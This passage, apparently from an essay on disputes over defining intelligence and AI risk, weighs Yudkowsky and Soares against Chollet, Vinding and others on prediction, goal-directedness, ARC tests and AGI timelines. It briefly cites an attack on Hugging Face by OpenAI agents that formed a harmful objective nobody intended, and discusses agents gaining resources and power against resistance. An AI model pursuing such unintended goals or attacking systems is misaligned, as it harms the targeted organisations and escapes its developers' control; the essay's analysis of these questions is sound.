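The two sides also disagree about whether an AI could become goal-directed without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction itself requires steering. A system trying to predict the physical world may need to design an experiment, notice halfway through that its magnets are too weak, and change the plan. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* praises their division of intelligence, but its reviewer thinks recent AI development strongly hints that prediction has plenty of room to improve. He contrasts his view with a MIRI paper arguing that some tasks require enough goal-directedness and general capability to cause a catastrophe if the AI is misaligned. He admits that neither side can explain much about why their intuitions about those tasks differ.

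The magnets show that a good predictor may have to plan, but not that it would acquire a lasting goal beyond making the prediction, or resist people who told it to stop. The attack on Hugging Face is more direct evidence against Chollet. OpenAI's developers had engineered the agents' autonomy, as Chollet said they would have to, but the harmful objective arose without anyone intending it.

### From cognitive ability to achieving goals

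Critics have also accused the risk writers of using "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability when they argue that machines can surpass people, but the power to achieve goals when they describe the consequences. The philosopher Magnus Vinding criticized this kind of shift in his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He restated his view in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), arguing that IQ covers only some cognitive abilities, and that cognitive abilities are only some of the things that enable people to achieve their goals. A brilliant general, for example, also needs an army to win many battles.

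In the same exchange, someone replied that the mathematician John von Neumann accomplished far more than anyone with an average brain could. Vinding agreed that such differences matter in many contexts, which leaves the question of how much. Von Neumann's example doesn't settle it, because he worked in institutions that other people had built and paid for. A stronger reply is that a capable agent can use its cognitive ability to obtain whatever else it needs, such as money, tools or human help. Bostrom lists acquiring resources as an instrumental goal for this reason. But an agent could fail to obtain them, so greater cognitive ability does not guarantee greater power.

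Chollet raised a related objection in an AI Podcast clip, saying that stories about an intelligence explosion tend to imagine a single agent whose brain is in charge and whose body merely takes orders. A commenter on *Disentangling competence and intelligence* gives a more everyday reason to separate the two abilities: a weak-willed person can be highly intelligent and still fail to do what would achieve their goals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, such a person predicts well but steers badly. The commenter would rather define intelligence as the ability to form accurate beliefs from experience.

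### "Today's models are not intelligent"

According to the description of the MLST interview, from November 2024, Chollet believes large language models have "near-zero intelligence". He meant that they are very poor at learning new things, not that they are useless. He told Patel that making models larger increases their skill and the range of tasks they can do. He also said that memorization can automate almost anything, as long as the task doesn't change.

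Patel asked Chollet whether AI would still be memorizing if it replaced all remote workers and produced trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said it could be. On that point alone, the two men would differ only in how they described the same economy, but Chollet insisted that the disagreement was more than semantic. He argued that developers can't train a model in advance on everything it will meet, because the world keeps changing. He therefore predicted that a self-driving car trained around San Francisco would fail in London, and that there would be more software engineers in five years. People can check these predictions without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

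Patel described how Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book. He thought this showed that training on vast data had made the model better at learning. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data. The result is hard to interpret because Chollet's explanation could cover any success unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as a new template.

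Chollet said he would change his mind if a language model solved 80% of the ARC puzzles without training designed to anticipate them. AI would then "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. Models have since done well on much newer ARC tests, but it is hard to tell how much their training was designed to anticipate those tests. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than a typical person who completed them, so "near-zero" is a poor description of its learning efficiency, at least in games of that kind.

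Chollet's expectations about AGI have changed as well, and he no longer expects a long wait. In June 2024, he told Carroll that no existing technology would lead to it. In March 2026, he discussed the possibility of AGI by 2030 in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to an automatic summary by Summify, he predicted that it would arrive by then, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of his test, and thought its code might run to fewer than 10,000 lines. He still doubted that the success of coding agents reflected greater fluid intelligence, and attributed their success partly to rewards that a computer can check.

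Chollet's doubts about language models also matter less to the risk argument than they may seem to. As a commenter on *LLMs won't lead to AGI* points out, people were arguing that AI could be an existential risk well before the current methods existed. If Chollet is right about 2030 and a short program learns new skills as efficiently as people do, both sides would call it intelligent but still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

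### Words, facts and purposes

The remaining disagreements call for different kinds of answer.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a very skilled program that can't learn intelligent? | Words | Saying which definition is in use |
| Will bottlenecks stop AI research from accelerating? | Facts | The pace of progress as AI does more of the research |
| Do large gains in cognitive ability bring large gains in power? | Facts | What capable agents achieve against people who resist them |
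| Does training produce harmful goals that nobody intended? | Facts | How trained agents behave in situations their developers did not plan |
| Should a test reward skill or efficient learning? | Purpose | Deciding what the test is for |

Even when both sides accept the same facts, they disagree about what a measure of intelligence is for. ARC Prize wants a measure that gives researchers a useful signal of progress towards human-like learning. It therefore rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, calling this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network, regardless of how much training that took. A hacking score helps with that decision, but it is little evidence of whether the model learns efficiently.

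Chalmers warns that some verbal disputes still matter because the words have practical consequences, as when people argue about what counts as torture. The word "intelligent" has such consequences too. Someone who hears that a model has near-zero intelligence may conclude that it is harmless, but in Chollet's sense the phrase describes only how poorly the model learns.
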